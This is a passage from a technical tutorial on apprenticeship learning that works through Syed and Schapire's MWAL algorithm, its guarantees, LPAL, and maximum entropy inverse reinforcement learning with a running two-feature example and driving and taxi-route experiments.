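The two forms also correspond to different tasks. The policy player's optimal strategy is a way to behave, while the reward player's is a set of weights under which the expert looks as good as possible. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) look for reward weights because they want to treat sepsis patients who differ in, for example, age and body weight. With a learned mapping from patient characteristics to rewards, they can produce a policy for a patient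 unlike any in the data. Whether such weights resemble an expert's real reward is discussed later.

The proof that v∗ ≥ 0 requires a learner that can find an optimal policy. Arbital's post describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star that the learning program cannot learn to collect. The reward player can put all its weight on stars, and the program may pursue them and miss points it could easily have scored. The post suggests that the human stop collecting stars, so the demonstration contains only what the program can reproduce. A noisy estimate of μ_E can cause a similar problem, because there may be no policy that attains it.

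### Solving the example

B alone guarantees an advantage of 0.1, the smaller of its two entries. Mixing in some of A raises the advantage on feature 1 and lowers it on feature 2. If the policy player follows A with probability a and B otherwise, the two advantages are

0.1 + 0.4a and 0.2 − 0.5a.

They are equal at a = 1/9, where both are 13/90 ≈ 0.144.

To check that no other mixture does better, we can find weights that make A and B equally good. The equation 0.5w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0.1w₁ + 0.2w₂ gives w = (5/9, 4/9). Under these weights, A and B each have an advantage of 0.144, C has 0.011 and D has −0.3. No mixture of the four can exceed 0.144 under them, so v∗ ≈ 0.144, and the optimal mixed policy is 1/9 of A and 8/9 of B.

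The learner's feature expectations are about (0.544, 0.544), and the expert's are (0.4, 0.4). The learner's advantage is the same on both features, so it gains 0.144 over the expert under every allowed reward. With γ = 0.9, this is 1.44 in discounted total reward. A learner who knew that only feature 1 mattered would follow A and gain 0.5 instead of 0.144, so uncertainty about the reward can greatly reduce the gain.

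The gain is also only an average over episodes. In one episode out of nine the learner follows A, which is 0.3 worse than the expert on feature 2. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, object to guarantees of this kind because a demonstrator's standards may change with experience, fatigue or the weather, so a learner that beats the average demonstration can still fall short of what the demonstrator would accept on a particular occasion. Their method trains the learner to beat individual demonstrations on every cost feature by a margin. For example, a simulated lunar lander that touches down closer to the pad and with less spin than the demonstrator's is better on those two features, however the demonstrator weighs them.

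### When the sign of a feature is wrong or unknown

The improvement over the expert depends on knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. A count of crashes, for instance, has to enter with a minus sign. Otherwise, every crash beyond the expert's would count as an improvement.

Suppose that feature 2 in the example is harmful and the true weights are (0.2, −0.8). The expert's value is 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24. The learner's is lower, about −0.327, because the optimal mixture collects more of feature 2. The learner never observes the true reward, so it cannot detect the mistake during the run. An imitator would have scored the same as the expert, because matching the expert's features gives the same value whatever the signs of the weights.

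A designer who is unsure of the signs can enter each feature twice, once as it is and once negated. Syed and Schapire also add a feature that is always zero, which turns k features into 2k + 1 and makes it possible to express every reward that Abbeel and Ng allow. In the example, the learner's worst advantage is then the smallest of

d₁, d₂, −d₁, −d₂ and 0.

If d₁ or d₂ differs from zero, one of these numbers is negative. The policy player can therefore guarantee at most zero, and only by matching the expert on both features. Since v∗ is never negative, it must be zero. One solution follows A in 7.5% of episodes, B in 60% and D in 32.5%, close to the mixture that the projection algorithm reached by round 3. The learner again uses D to avoid exceeding the expert.

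Doubling every feature is unnecessary if only some signs are in doubt. Syed proves that an optimal mixed policy matches the expert on each feature that appears with both signs, and is free to improve on the rest. If only feature 2 is in doubt, the learner must hold it at 0.4 but can raise feature 1 from 0.4 to 0.66 by following A in 40% of episodes and B in 60%. This policy and plain imitation both achieve the game's value of zero, so Syed studies a stricter standard, lexicographic optimality, which breaks ties between strategies by comparing their second-worst rows, then their third-worst, and so on. In this example, it selects the policy that raises feature 1 to 0.66.

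The choice of features determines how much the learner can gain. With a single feature of known sign, the problem reduces to ordinary planning, and the demonstrations are unnecessary. If the designer instead supplies a positive and a negative indicator for every state, the features can express any reward up to scale. The learner then knows essentially nothing about the reward and has to copy how often the expert visits each state.

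Units matter too, even though the unknown weights are supposed to handle trade-offs between features. Syed asks whether a car would drive differently if its speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. In the two-feature example, measuring feature 2 in units half as large doubles the second row of the matrix and raises the share of A from 1/9 to 3/14. Positive rescaling can change which policy the learner chooses, but not whether v∗ is positive, because a policy with more of every feature still has more after rescaling.

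### Learning without an expert

Syed and Schapire obtain a version without demonstrations by setting μ_E to zero. The policy player then solves

max_q min_w w·μ(q),

which gives the policy with the best worst-case reward. In the example, the solution is again 1/9 of A and 8/9 of B, with a guaranteed value of 0.544. Removing the expert changes nothing here because the expert's entries are equal, and subtracting the same number from every row does not affect the optimal strategies. For the same reason, demonstrations of D, the worst policy on both features, would also lead to this mixture.

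Demonstrations affect the solution when the expert favours one feature. If the expert's feature expectations were (0.6, 0.3), the learner would follow A in 4/9 of episodes instead of 1/9, and v∗ would be about 0.078. The expert's balance between features sets the learner's starting trade-off. Without an expert, the zero point of each feature sets it. Adding 0.2 to feature 2 in every state would then raise the share of A from 1/9 to 1/3, but with an expert, the constant cancels.

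The no-expert version depends even more on the signs. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, note that if the weights can be any vector of length at most 1, the solution is the policy whose feature expectations have the smallest length, which is D in the example. When any feature might be harmful and no expert shows otherwise, the cautious choice is to collect as little of everything as possible. If the features instead record which state the learner is in, the solution is the policy that spreads its visits across states as evenly as possible.

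### Why the players need to remember earlier rounds

If each player responds only to the other's latest move, play can cycle forever. Suppose the reward player starts by counting only feature 1, and the policy player answers with A. Since A is weak on feature 2, the reward player switches to counting only feature 2, and the policy player answers with C. But C is weak on feature 1, so the reward player switches back and the cycle repeats.

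B never appears in this cycle, although it makes up most of the optimal mixture. The latest policy is always 0.3 worse than the expert on one feature. Averaging the policies, half A and half C, guarantees an advantage of 0.05, which is better but still well below 0.144 and does not improve with more rounds. If the policy player had responded to the average of the two rewards, (1/2, 1/2), it would have chosen B, which has an advantage of 0.15, compared with 0.1 for A and 0.05 for C.

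According to Arbital's post, this kind of loop is why Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm looks for a reward that separates the expert from every earlier policy, not just the latest one. The projection algorithm summarizes the earlier policies in μ̄. Syed describes double oracle, an earlier method by McMahan and colleagues in which each player best-responds to an optimal strategy for the smaller game made up of the moves played so far. In the loop above, it would add B in the next round, but in general its guarantee allows as many rounds as there are policies.

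Having either player run a no-regret algorithm also avoids the loop. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), the policy player runs one for a similar max-min problem. Multiplicative weights is impractical over so many policies, so the policy player finds the best policy for the sum of all past reward weights plus random noise. Syed and Schapire instead have the reward player use multiplicative weights, which gradually raises the weight on a feature where the learner keeps falling behind the expert.

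## The MWAL algorithm step by step

Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL) is Syed and Schapire's algorithm for solving the demonstration game. The reward player runs multiplicative weights over the k features, and the policy player best-responds by solving an ordinary planning problem.

### The algorithm

The inputs are a Markov decision process without its reward, k features with values between −1 and 1, an estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations, and a number of rounds T. The reward player gives every feature a weight of 1 and sets

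β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

Each round t then has five steps:

1. Divide the weights by their sum to get the reward weights wₜ.
2. Find an optimal policy πₜ for the reward wₜ·φ(s).
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations μₜ.
4. Rescale the learner's advantage on each feature: xₜ(i) = ((1 − γ)(μₜ(i) − μ̂_E(i)) + 2) / 4.
5. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power xₜ(i).

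After T rounds, the algorithm returns the mixed policy ψ, which draws one of π₁, …, π_T with probability 1/T each.

Planning and computing feature expectations take up nearly all of the running time. For planning, the learner can use any standard method, such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The expert's feature expectations, μ_E, do not affect this step, because w·μ_E is the same for every policy. The learner can compute its own policy's feature expectations by solving k systems of linear equations, one per feature, or estimate them by iteration.

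The rescaling puts the payoffs in the range that the regret bound requires. A feature between −1 and 1 has a discounted total between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ puts this total between −1 and 1, so the difference between the learner's scaled total and the expert's lies between −2 and 2. Adding 2 and dividing by 4 gives a payoff between 0 and 1, which equals 1/2 when the learner's total matches the expert's.

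Freund and Schapire tuned this formula for β to a known limit L on the best option's total loss. Here L = T because no rescaled payoff exceeds 1. The corresponding learning rate η = −ln β is about √(2 ln k / T), half the rate that minimises the general regret bound.

The reward player's loss on a feature is the learner's advantage on it, so weight shifts away from features on which the learner is well ahead of the expert. The next plan then places more emphasis on features on which the learner is behind. Because the algorithm normalises the weights, a feature's weight falls roughly when the learner's advantage on it is above the weighted average over all features. A feature can therefore gain weight even while the learner beats the expert on it, if the learner's lead on the other features is larger.

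### A run of 100 rounds

In the two-feature example, policy A's normalised advantages over the expert are 0.5 and −0.3, and policy B's are 0.1 and 0.2. The best mixed policy follows A in one episode out of nine and guarantees v∗ ≈ 0.144. With T = 100, β is 0.895 and η is 0.111.

| Round | Weight on feature 1 | A's weighted advantage | B's weighted advantage | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
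| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.1000 | 0.1500 | B |
| 41 | 0.5278 | 0.1222 | 0.1472 | B |
| 81 | 0.5554 | 0.1443 | 0.1445 | B |
| 82 | 0.5561 | 0.1449 | 0.1444 | A |
| 83 | 0.5506 | 0.1405 | 0.1449 | B |
| 91 | 0.5561 | 0.1449 | 0.1444 | A |
| 100 | 0.5561 | 0.1449 | 0.1444 | A |

B's rescaled payoffs are 0.525 and 0.55, so each round of B multiplies the ratio of feature 1's weight to feature 2's by exp(0.111 × 0.025) ≈ 1.0028. A becomes the better policy only when this ratio passes 1.25, which takes 81 rounds. One round of A undoes exactly eight rounds of B, so from then on play repeats every nine rounds, with A once and B eight times. This cycle is the optimal mixture, but it starts too late to make up most of the average. The returned policy follows B in 97% of episodes and A in 3%. Its advantages on the two features are 0.112 and 0.185, so its worst-case advantage is 0.112, which is 0.032 below v∗.

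The algorithm starts slowly because B's two advantages differ by only 0.1, the rescaling divides this difference by 4, and η is small. The rescaling could divide by 2 instead, because the features in this example lie between 0 and 1 and so the normalised advantages lie between −1 and 1. With that change and twice the learning rate, A first appears in round 22 and the worst-case advantage is 0.136.

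Longer runs also help, but η shrinks as T grows, so the opening phase lasts about 7.6√T rounds:

| T | Rounds of B before the first A | Worst-case advantage | Shortfall from v∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 245 | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 763 | 0.141 | 0.003 |

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives the update without rescaling. With γ = 0.9, this makes the steps 40 times as large. In the example, the first A then comes after only three rounds of B, and the worst-case advantage after 100 rounds is 0.144. But the payoffs now lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the regret bound no longer applies.

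### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose first that the learner plans exactly, computes feature expectations exactly and knows the expert's. Let Δ be the reward player's average regret on the rescaled payoffs. Then

v∗ ≤ (1/T) Σₜ wₜ·(μₜ − μ_E) ≤ min_w (1/T) Σₜ w·(μₜ − μ_E) + 4Δ/(1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because v∗ is the minimum, over allowed rewards, of a best response's advantage, and πₜ is a best response to wₜ. The second is the regret bound, with a factor of 4/(1 − γ) to undo the rescaling. The average of the μₜ is the feature expectation vector of the mixed policy ψ, so the last minimum is ψ's advantage under the worst reward. ψ's advantage under the true reward is at least as large.

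In practice every quantity is approximate. Syed's thesis uses the same chain of inequalities to derive how much each approximation reduces the guarantee, with the following results.

| Source of error | Definition | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Each πₜ is within ε_P of optimal for its reward | ε_P |
| Feature estimation | Each entry of the learner's estimated feature expectations is within ε_F | 2ε_F |
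| Trajectory length | Cutting the expert's trajectories short changes no feature expectation by more than ε_H | 2ε_H |
| Features that cannot express the reward | The best allowed weights give a reward within ε_R of the true one in every state | 2ε_R/(1 − γ) |
| Finite number of rounds | Remaining regret | ε′ |
| Finite number of trajectories | Sampling error in μ̂_E | 2ε′ |

Most of the errors count twice because they enter the argument twice. The error in μ̂_E, for example, enters once when the estimate replaces the true μ_E in v∗, and again at the end, when μ_E replaces the estimate. The reward misfit affects both the learner's value and the expert's, and it is divided by 1 − γ because it can recur at every time step.

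Syed and Schapire's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v∗ − ε,

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of expert trajectories m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²,

where 3ε′ is whatever remains of ε after subtracting the first four errors in the table. Here v∗ is in discounted totals, which would be 1.44 in the two-feature example with γ = 0.9.

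With 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and none of the first four errors, ε′ is 1/3, and the theorem requires solving about 9,300 planning problems and observing about 10,800 expert trajectories. If instead ε_P = 0.1, ε_F = ε_H = 0.05 and ε_R = 0.01, the errors use up half of ε, so both requirements quadruple. Trajectories of 53 steps are long enough for this ε_H. Of the four errors, the guarantee is most sensitive to the reward misfit. If ε_R is 0.05, it uses up all of ε by itself, and no amount of data or computation can restore the guarantee.

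The theorem gives such large figures for several reasons. When γ = 0.9, values can range from −10 to 10, so an error of 1 is only 5% of the range, and 1/(1 − γ)² contributes a factor of 100. Dividing ε into three equal parts contributes another factor of 9. The regret bound also allows for the worst possible sequence of policies, and the trajectory bound allows for features whose totals vary over their whole range from one trajectory to the next. In the 100-round example, the thesis's bound of 0.125 on Δ allows a normalised shortfall of 0.50, while the actual shortfall was 0.032.

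However, the published constant for T is too small for the proof in the thesis. The proof divides the regret by 1 − γ when it undoes the rescaling, but omits the factor of 4. Restoring that factor multiplies the required T by 16, to about 149,000. Using the sharper regret bound √(ln k / (2T)), with η tuned to match, reduces this to about 16,600. If the learner also knows the expert's feature expectations exactly, the regret can use the whole error allowance ε, and about 1,840 rounds are enough. T still depends on k, ε and γ in the same way.

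The theorem assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Belogolovsky and colleagues note that most work treats learning them as a separate supervised problem, solved before apprenticeship learning begins. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates the transitions from the expert's trajectories. It uses the estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often, and makes all other pairs lead to an artificial dead state. This adds an error of order ε, but the number of trajectories required now grows with the cube of the number of states. For 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, their expression exceeds nine million, not counting its unstated constant. The learner also can't rely on finding improvements that depend on actions the expert rarely took, since the model sends those actions to the dead state.

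### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL and the projection algorithm in a simulator with a three-lane highway and random traffic. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise. The off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. Larger values are better for all three features, as the game requires.

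One demonstrator drove at top speed without caring about collisions. Another drove slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass. In a third test, MWAL had no demonstrator.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
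| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced the behavior of both experts. MWAL matched the fast expert's speed with half as many collisions. It did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because v∗ was zero and a slower car would have done worse than the expert on speed. MWAL could do better than the bad expert on every feature, so v∗ was positive and its policy was largely unlike the demonstration.

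Without an expert, MWAL drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. Syed explains that at any higher speed some collisions would be unavoidable, and the reward player could put all its weight on the collision feature. No policy has a better worst case than driving slowly, staying on the road and hitting nothing, which scores 1/2 on all three features, because the collision feature can never exceed 1/2. MWAL still preferred medium speed because multiplicative weights never reduces a weight to exactly zero, so each plan gives speed some value and MWAL chooses the faster of two equally safe policies.

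The experiment confirms that MWAL can beat a poor demonstrator when the designer has given every feature the right sign. It doesn't test how often designers get the signs right, and both experts were bad in ways that the features already marked as bad. The published results come from one small simulator and omit error bars, the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations. They provide little evidence about how MWAL would perform with noisy estimates or with features that express the reward poorly.

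### How many planning problems the alternatives need

MWAL and the projection algorithm do the same computation in each round, so we can compare their total computation by counting rounds. With all constants omitted, the worst-case bounds for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 are as follows.

| Method | Order of the bound | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, original analysis | k ln(k/(ε(1 − γ))) / (ε(1 − γ))² | 4,600 | 921,000 |
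| Projection, Frank-Wolfe analysis | k / (ε(1 − γ))² | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| MWAL | ln k / (ε(1 − γ))² | 230 | 690 |

The projection algorithm's bounds grow with k because it has to make the Euclidean distance to the expert small. With 1,000 features, an error of 0.03 on each gives a distance of 0.95. If the reward weights sum to 1, however, the error in value is at most the largest error on a single feature, so MWAL only has to control that largest error.

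Halving ε quadruples MWAL's number of rounds. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the standard analysis of MWAL cannot improve on this rate because it relies on a worst-case regret bound. The number of rounds in their Frank-Wolfe variant with away steps grows only with log(1/ε).

An ordinary projection step can reduce an old policy's share only by mixing in a new policy, which shrinks all the old shares together. A useless early policy therefore loses its share slowly, while the mixture zigzags towards the expert. In each round, the variant considers moving either towards the best policy for the current reward or directly away from the policy in the mixture that does worst under that reward. It makes the move with the steeper predicted improvement, and it can drop a policy from the mixture altogether.

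Zahavy and colleagues prove that after t rounds of this variant the squared distance to the expert has shrunk by at least a factor of

exp(−ρt/2), where ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(4k).

The constant C is the facial distance, the smallest gap between a face of the set of possible feature expectations and the corners not on that face. In the two-feature example, corner B sticks out only slightly beyond the line from corner A to corner C, so the normalised facial distance is 0.113. Even with the example's exact diameter instead of the general bound, the theorem guarantees only that the squared distance halves every 490 rounds. The ordinary projection algorithm came within 0.006 of the expert by round 3.

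Their experiments support the variant more strongly than this bound does. In ten runs each on a 5×5 grid and a driving simulator, it came clearly closer to the expert than the ordinary projection algorithm did in the same number of rounds. However, the variant still aims only to match the expert.

### From a mixed policy to a single one

A mixed policy is awkward to deploy. Syed observes that its component policies may behave very differently, which makes the mixture's behaviour hard to describe. The last policy alone may be a poor substitute. In the 100-round example, that policy is A, which is 0.3 worse than the expert on feature 2. Syed proves that the last policy is good enough in long runs if the lexicographically optimal strategy has a different payoff on every feature. The example fails this condition because its optimal mixture has the same advantage on both features.

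The learner can always convert a mixed policy into a stationary one, which uses the same action probabilities every time it reaches a state. The method is to average the occupancy measures and then read off the action probabilities:

π(a|s) = x̄(s, a) / Σ_b x̄(s, b).

On the toy motorway, the driver tosses a coin to choose between keeping right and weaving. The average occupancy in the right lane is 5 for staying and 2.63 for changing, so the stationary policy stays with probability 5/7.63 ≈ 0.655. In the left lane it always changes back. This policy spends 7.63 discounted steps in the right lane, the same as the coin-tossing driver, and has the same feature expectations. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would instead give a 0.5 probability of staying in the right lane and only 6.90 steps there, because it weights the policies equally even though a driver who keeps right spends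 more time in that lane than one who weaves.

### Solving the game as one linear program

Occupancy measures also make it possible to solve the whole game directly. Syed and Schapire rejected linear programming in 2007 because the game matrix has a column for every policy. A year later, Syed and colleagues replaced the probabilities of all those policies with the occupancies x(s, a). Their linear program, called LPAL, is to maximise y subject to

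y ≤ Σ x(s, a) φᵢ(s) − μ̂_E(i) for every feature i,

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs, together with the flow equations that define valid occupancy measures and x ≥ 0. The largest possible y is the value of the game, and dividing the occupancies as above gives one stationary policy. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 features, the program has 401 variables, 100 equations and 10 further inequalities, apart from the requirement that occupancies be non-negative. The game matrix has about 10⁶⁰ columns.

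The methods were timed on square grids divided into regions, with one feature per region and an expert whose policy was optimal for the true reward. The times below are the average seconds needed to reach 95% of the expert's value. MWAL-Dual is a version of MWAL that plans by linear programming in every round so that it can return a stationary policy.

| Grid | Features | MWAL with policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
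|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 64 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 256×256 | 64 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |
| 48×48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |

LPAL was fastest throughout, by a factor of more than 100 in the last row. It requires an explicit table of transition probabilities, whereas MWAL can use any planner, including one designed for problems too large for such a table. Later work has kept the linear-programming view without requiring the table. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, add a penalty for rewards that differ from a prior guess and solve the resulting min-max problem by stochastic mirror descent on sampled transitions.

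LPAL and MWAL have the same guarantee, but they did not perform equally well with suboptimal experts. In the driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. When the reward counted only the expert's best feature, both algorithms matched the expert. The next table shows average values over 10,000 random rewards.

| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
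|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The random weights evidently did not sum to 1, because if they had, the average values could not have exceeded about 6.7. This affects the scale of the numbers but not the ranking of the methods.

Each expert was already optimal on one feature, so v∗ was zero in all three tests. Many policies achieve a worst-case advantage of zero, and nothing in LPAL favors one that also does better on the other features. MWAL keeps some weight on every feature, so its planning step never returns a policy when another is at least as good on all features and better on one. Syed suspects that lexicographic optimality explains the difference, but the theorem that would establish this for MWAL requires the same condition on payoffs as the result about the last policy.

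## What the fitted reward means and how many demonstrations it needs

In each round of MWAL, the reward player in Syed and Schapire's game chooses reward weights to make the learner score poorly relative to the expert. These weights are not an estimate of the expert's reward, though they are easily mistaken for one. MWAL returns only a mixed policy, although Arora and Doshi, for example, describe the weights as its output.

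### Equilibrium weights and true weights

In the two-feature example, where the expert's feature expectations are (0.4, 0.4), the equilibrium weights are (5/9, 4/9). MWAL's last weights in the 100-round run were almost exactly these, and its average weights were about (0.533, 0.467). The calculation doesn't use the true weights, because the game matrix contains only feature expectations. The same demonstrations therefore lead to the same weights whether the expert cares only about feature 1 or only about feature 2.

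Different demonstrations often lead to the same weights, which mark a point where the best policy changes. Policies A and B are equally good at (5/9, 4/9), and the expert's features cancel when the two are compared, so an expert with feature expectations (0.6, 0.3) also gives the same weights. If the expert's second feature exceeds the first by a little more than 0.1, the optimal mixture switches to B and C, and the weights jump to (1/3, 2/3).

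Now suppose that the expert cares only about feature 1 and always follows A, which is optimal. A is the best policy for every weight on feature 1 from 5/9 to 1, and all of these weights are equilibrium strategies for the reward player. In a run of 100 rounds, MWAL starts from equal weights and chooses B nine times, which raises the weight on feature 1 to 0.556. It then chooses A, which matches the expert, so the weights stop changing. The true weight is 1, but the fitted weight ends up at the low end of the range because it started at 0.5.

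### Ambiguity in both directions

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call recovering exact reward weights an ill-posed problem. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 rules out the all-zero reward and rescaled copies of a reward, but it can still leave a range of possible values for a weight, such as 5/9 to 1.

The reverse problem also arises. As *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, different behaviours can be optimal for the same reward. Matching the expert's features does not settle the behaviour either. Each of these mixtures has feature expectations (0.4, 0.4):

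| A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 60% | 0% | 32.5% | 0.87 |
| 37.5% | 0% | 42.9% | 19.6% | 1.05 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 |

The last column is the entropy, −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, which is larger when a distribution spreads its probability more evenly. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's features, because any other choice would imply preferences that the features don't justify.

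### An entropy bonus for the policy player

The same idea fits into the demonstration game as a bonus for the policy player, who now maximises

w·μ(π) + αH(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and α > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The weights w no longer have to sum to 1.

Treat the choice among A, B, C and D as a single decision. The calculation that produced the multiplicative weights update then gives one best distribution:

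pⱼ = exp(w·μⱼ/α) / (the sum of the same expression over all options).

This is the soft-optimal policy. Ties no longer matter, because equally good options have equal probability. Doubling w makes the choices more consistent, so the policy now depends on the size of the reward. Demonstrations can determine only the ratio w/α, so a learner who assumes an α half as large will fit weights half as large.

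A reward of zero now predicts that the expert chooses uniformly at random, so it fits only an expert whose features match that behaviour. The expert with features (0.4, 0.4) happens to match it, so the fitted weights are (0, 0), while the equilibrium weights for the same data are (5/9, 4/9).

When there are several steps, the learner works backwards from the end of the episode. For each state s and action a, it computes

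Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],
V(s) = α ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α),
π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α),

where s′ is the next state and V is zero after the last step. Here H(π) is the expected sum of the entropies of the action choices along the way. This version is maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation at the time.

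Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. An earlier kind of model randomises at each junction according to the value of the best route beyond it. That model gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, so a route's probability depends on where the roads fork. The soft value V avoids this because it is higher when several good routes remain.

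The reward player minimises the loss

L(w) = max_π [w·μ(π) + αH(π)] − w·μ̂_E,

where μ̂_E is the average of the expert's observed feature totals. For any fixed policy, the expression is a straight-line function of w, and a maximum of such functions is convex. This is true even without the bonus, but then the loss has flat stretches. For the expert who always follows A, it is zero for every weight on feature 1 from 5/9 to 1. The bonus makes the loss smooth and gives it curvature in every direction that changes the soft-optimal behaviour.

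### The gradient and its exponentiated form

A small change in w affects L directly, through the two products with w, and indirectly, because the best policy changes. The indirect effect is zero to first order, since the policy already maximises the expression. Therefore

∇L(w) = μ(π_w) − μ̂_E,

the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's. Up to rescaling, this is the loss vector that MWAL uses. The exponentiated gradient step is

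w(i) ← w(i) · exp(−η(μ(π_w)(i) − μ̂_E(i))).

Unlike MWAL's update, it uses a soft-optimal policy and does not normalise the weights, because their total size now carries information.

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal for weights (2, 1) with α = 1. The expert chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.426, 0.315, 0.173 and 0.086, and has feature expectations (0.567, 0.379). A learner who starts with weights (1, 1) has feature expectations (0.459, 0.443). With η = 5, the learner's weights are (1.71, 0.73) after one step and (1.83, 0.74) after two, and they converge to (2, 1). The equilibrium weights for this expert are still (5/9, 4/9), whereas the true weights scaled to sum to 1 are (2/3, 1/3).

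The early maximum entropy papers used such steps. Ziebart and colleagues report using online exponentiated gradient descent in their experiments. *Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012), which predicts where pedestrians in video recordings will walk, gives the update without normalisation. Both papers write the gradient as expert minus learner because they maximise a likelihood instead of minimising a loss. Weights that start positive stay positive, so a designer still has to know each feature's sign or enter the feature twice with opposite signs.

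Ziebart and colleagues collected about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, cyclic or noisy. They fitted weights for 22 road features on a fifth of the remaining trips, then predicted the routes of the rest from their starts and destinations.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
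| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Randomising at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The results support using the model to predict routes. They are weaker evidence about the drivers' preferences, because nobody knows the true weights and quite different weights can predict similar routes.

### When the min-max fit is maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood would choose the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the expert's observed actions the highest probability. The formula for π shows how this compares with minimising L. Taking logarithms and adding up over an expert trajectory from a fixed starting state gives

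−α Σₜ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) = [V(s₁) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + Σₜ [V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]].

The left-hand side is α times the negative log-likelihood. The first bracket is the min-max loss on this trajectory. The last sum measures luck, since each term compares the value of the state the expert reached with the value expected after the expert's action.

If transitions are deterministic, the luck term is zero and the two methods have the same solutions. With random transitions, the term is zero on average but not in a finite set of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove both results in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026. With unlimited data, the loss exceeds its smallest possible value by α times the excess KL divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learner's.

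They also give a two-step example in which luck makes the likelihood hard to optimise. In the starting state x, action a always leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, the reward for a is w_x in state x and w_y in state y, and the reward for b is zero. In the only demonstration, the demonstrator chooses b, reaches y and then chooses a. With α = 1, the loss and the luck term are as follows.

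| (w_x, w_y) | Min-max loss | Luck term | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, but its negative log-likelihood is higher than both of theirs. This can't happen with a convex function, so a search that only moves downhill may stop at a poor solution. The min-max loss is convex, but it counts luck as part of what the expert achieved. Likelihood uses the data more efficiently because it depends only on the action chosen in each state the expert reached. Ziebart and colleagues noted this trade-off in 2008. It is still unknown whether one algorithm can combine the data efficiency of likelihood with fast computation.

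### What the entropy bonus leaves undetermined

Some rewards can't be distinguished even with unlimited data. Suppose a car on the toy motorway starts in the right lane and drives for a fixed number of steps, without discounting. A second reward subtracts 1 from the original for every move to the left lane, adds 1 for every move back, and adds 1 at the end if the car is still on the left. These changes cancel on every drive, so both rewards give each drive the same total and no behaviour can distinguish them.

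This is potential shaping, which in general adds ψ(s) − E[ψ(s′)] to the reward, where ψ is any function of the state and may vary with time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal trajectories exactly when they differ by such a term, apart from changes that affect only events of probability zero. Earlier work had proved this for finite state and action sets, and they extend it to continuous ones.

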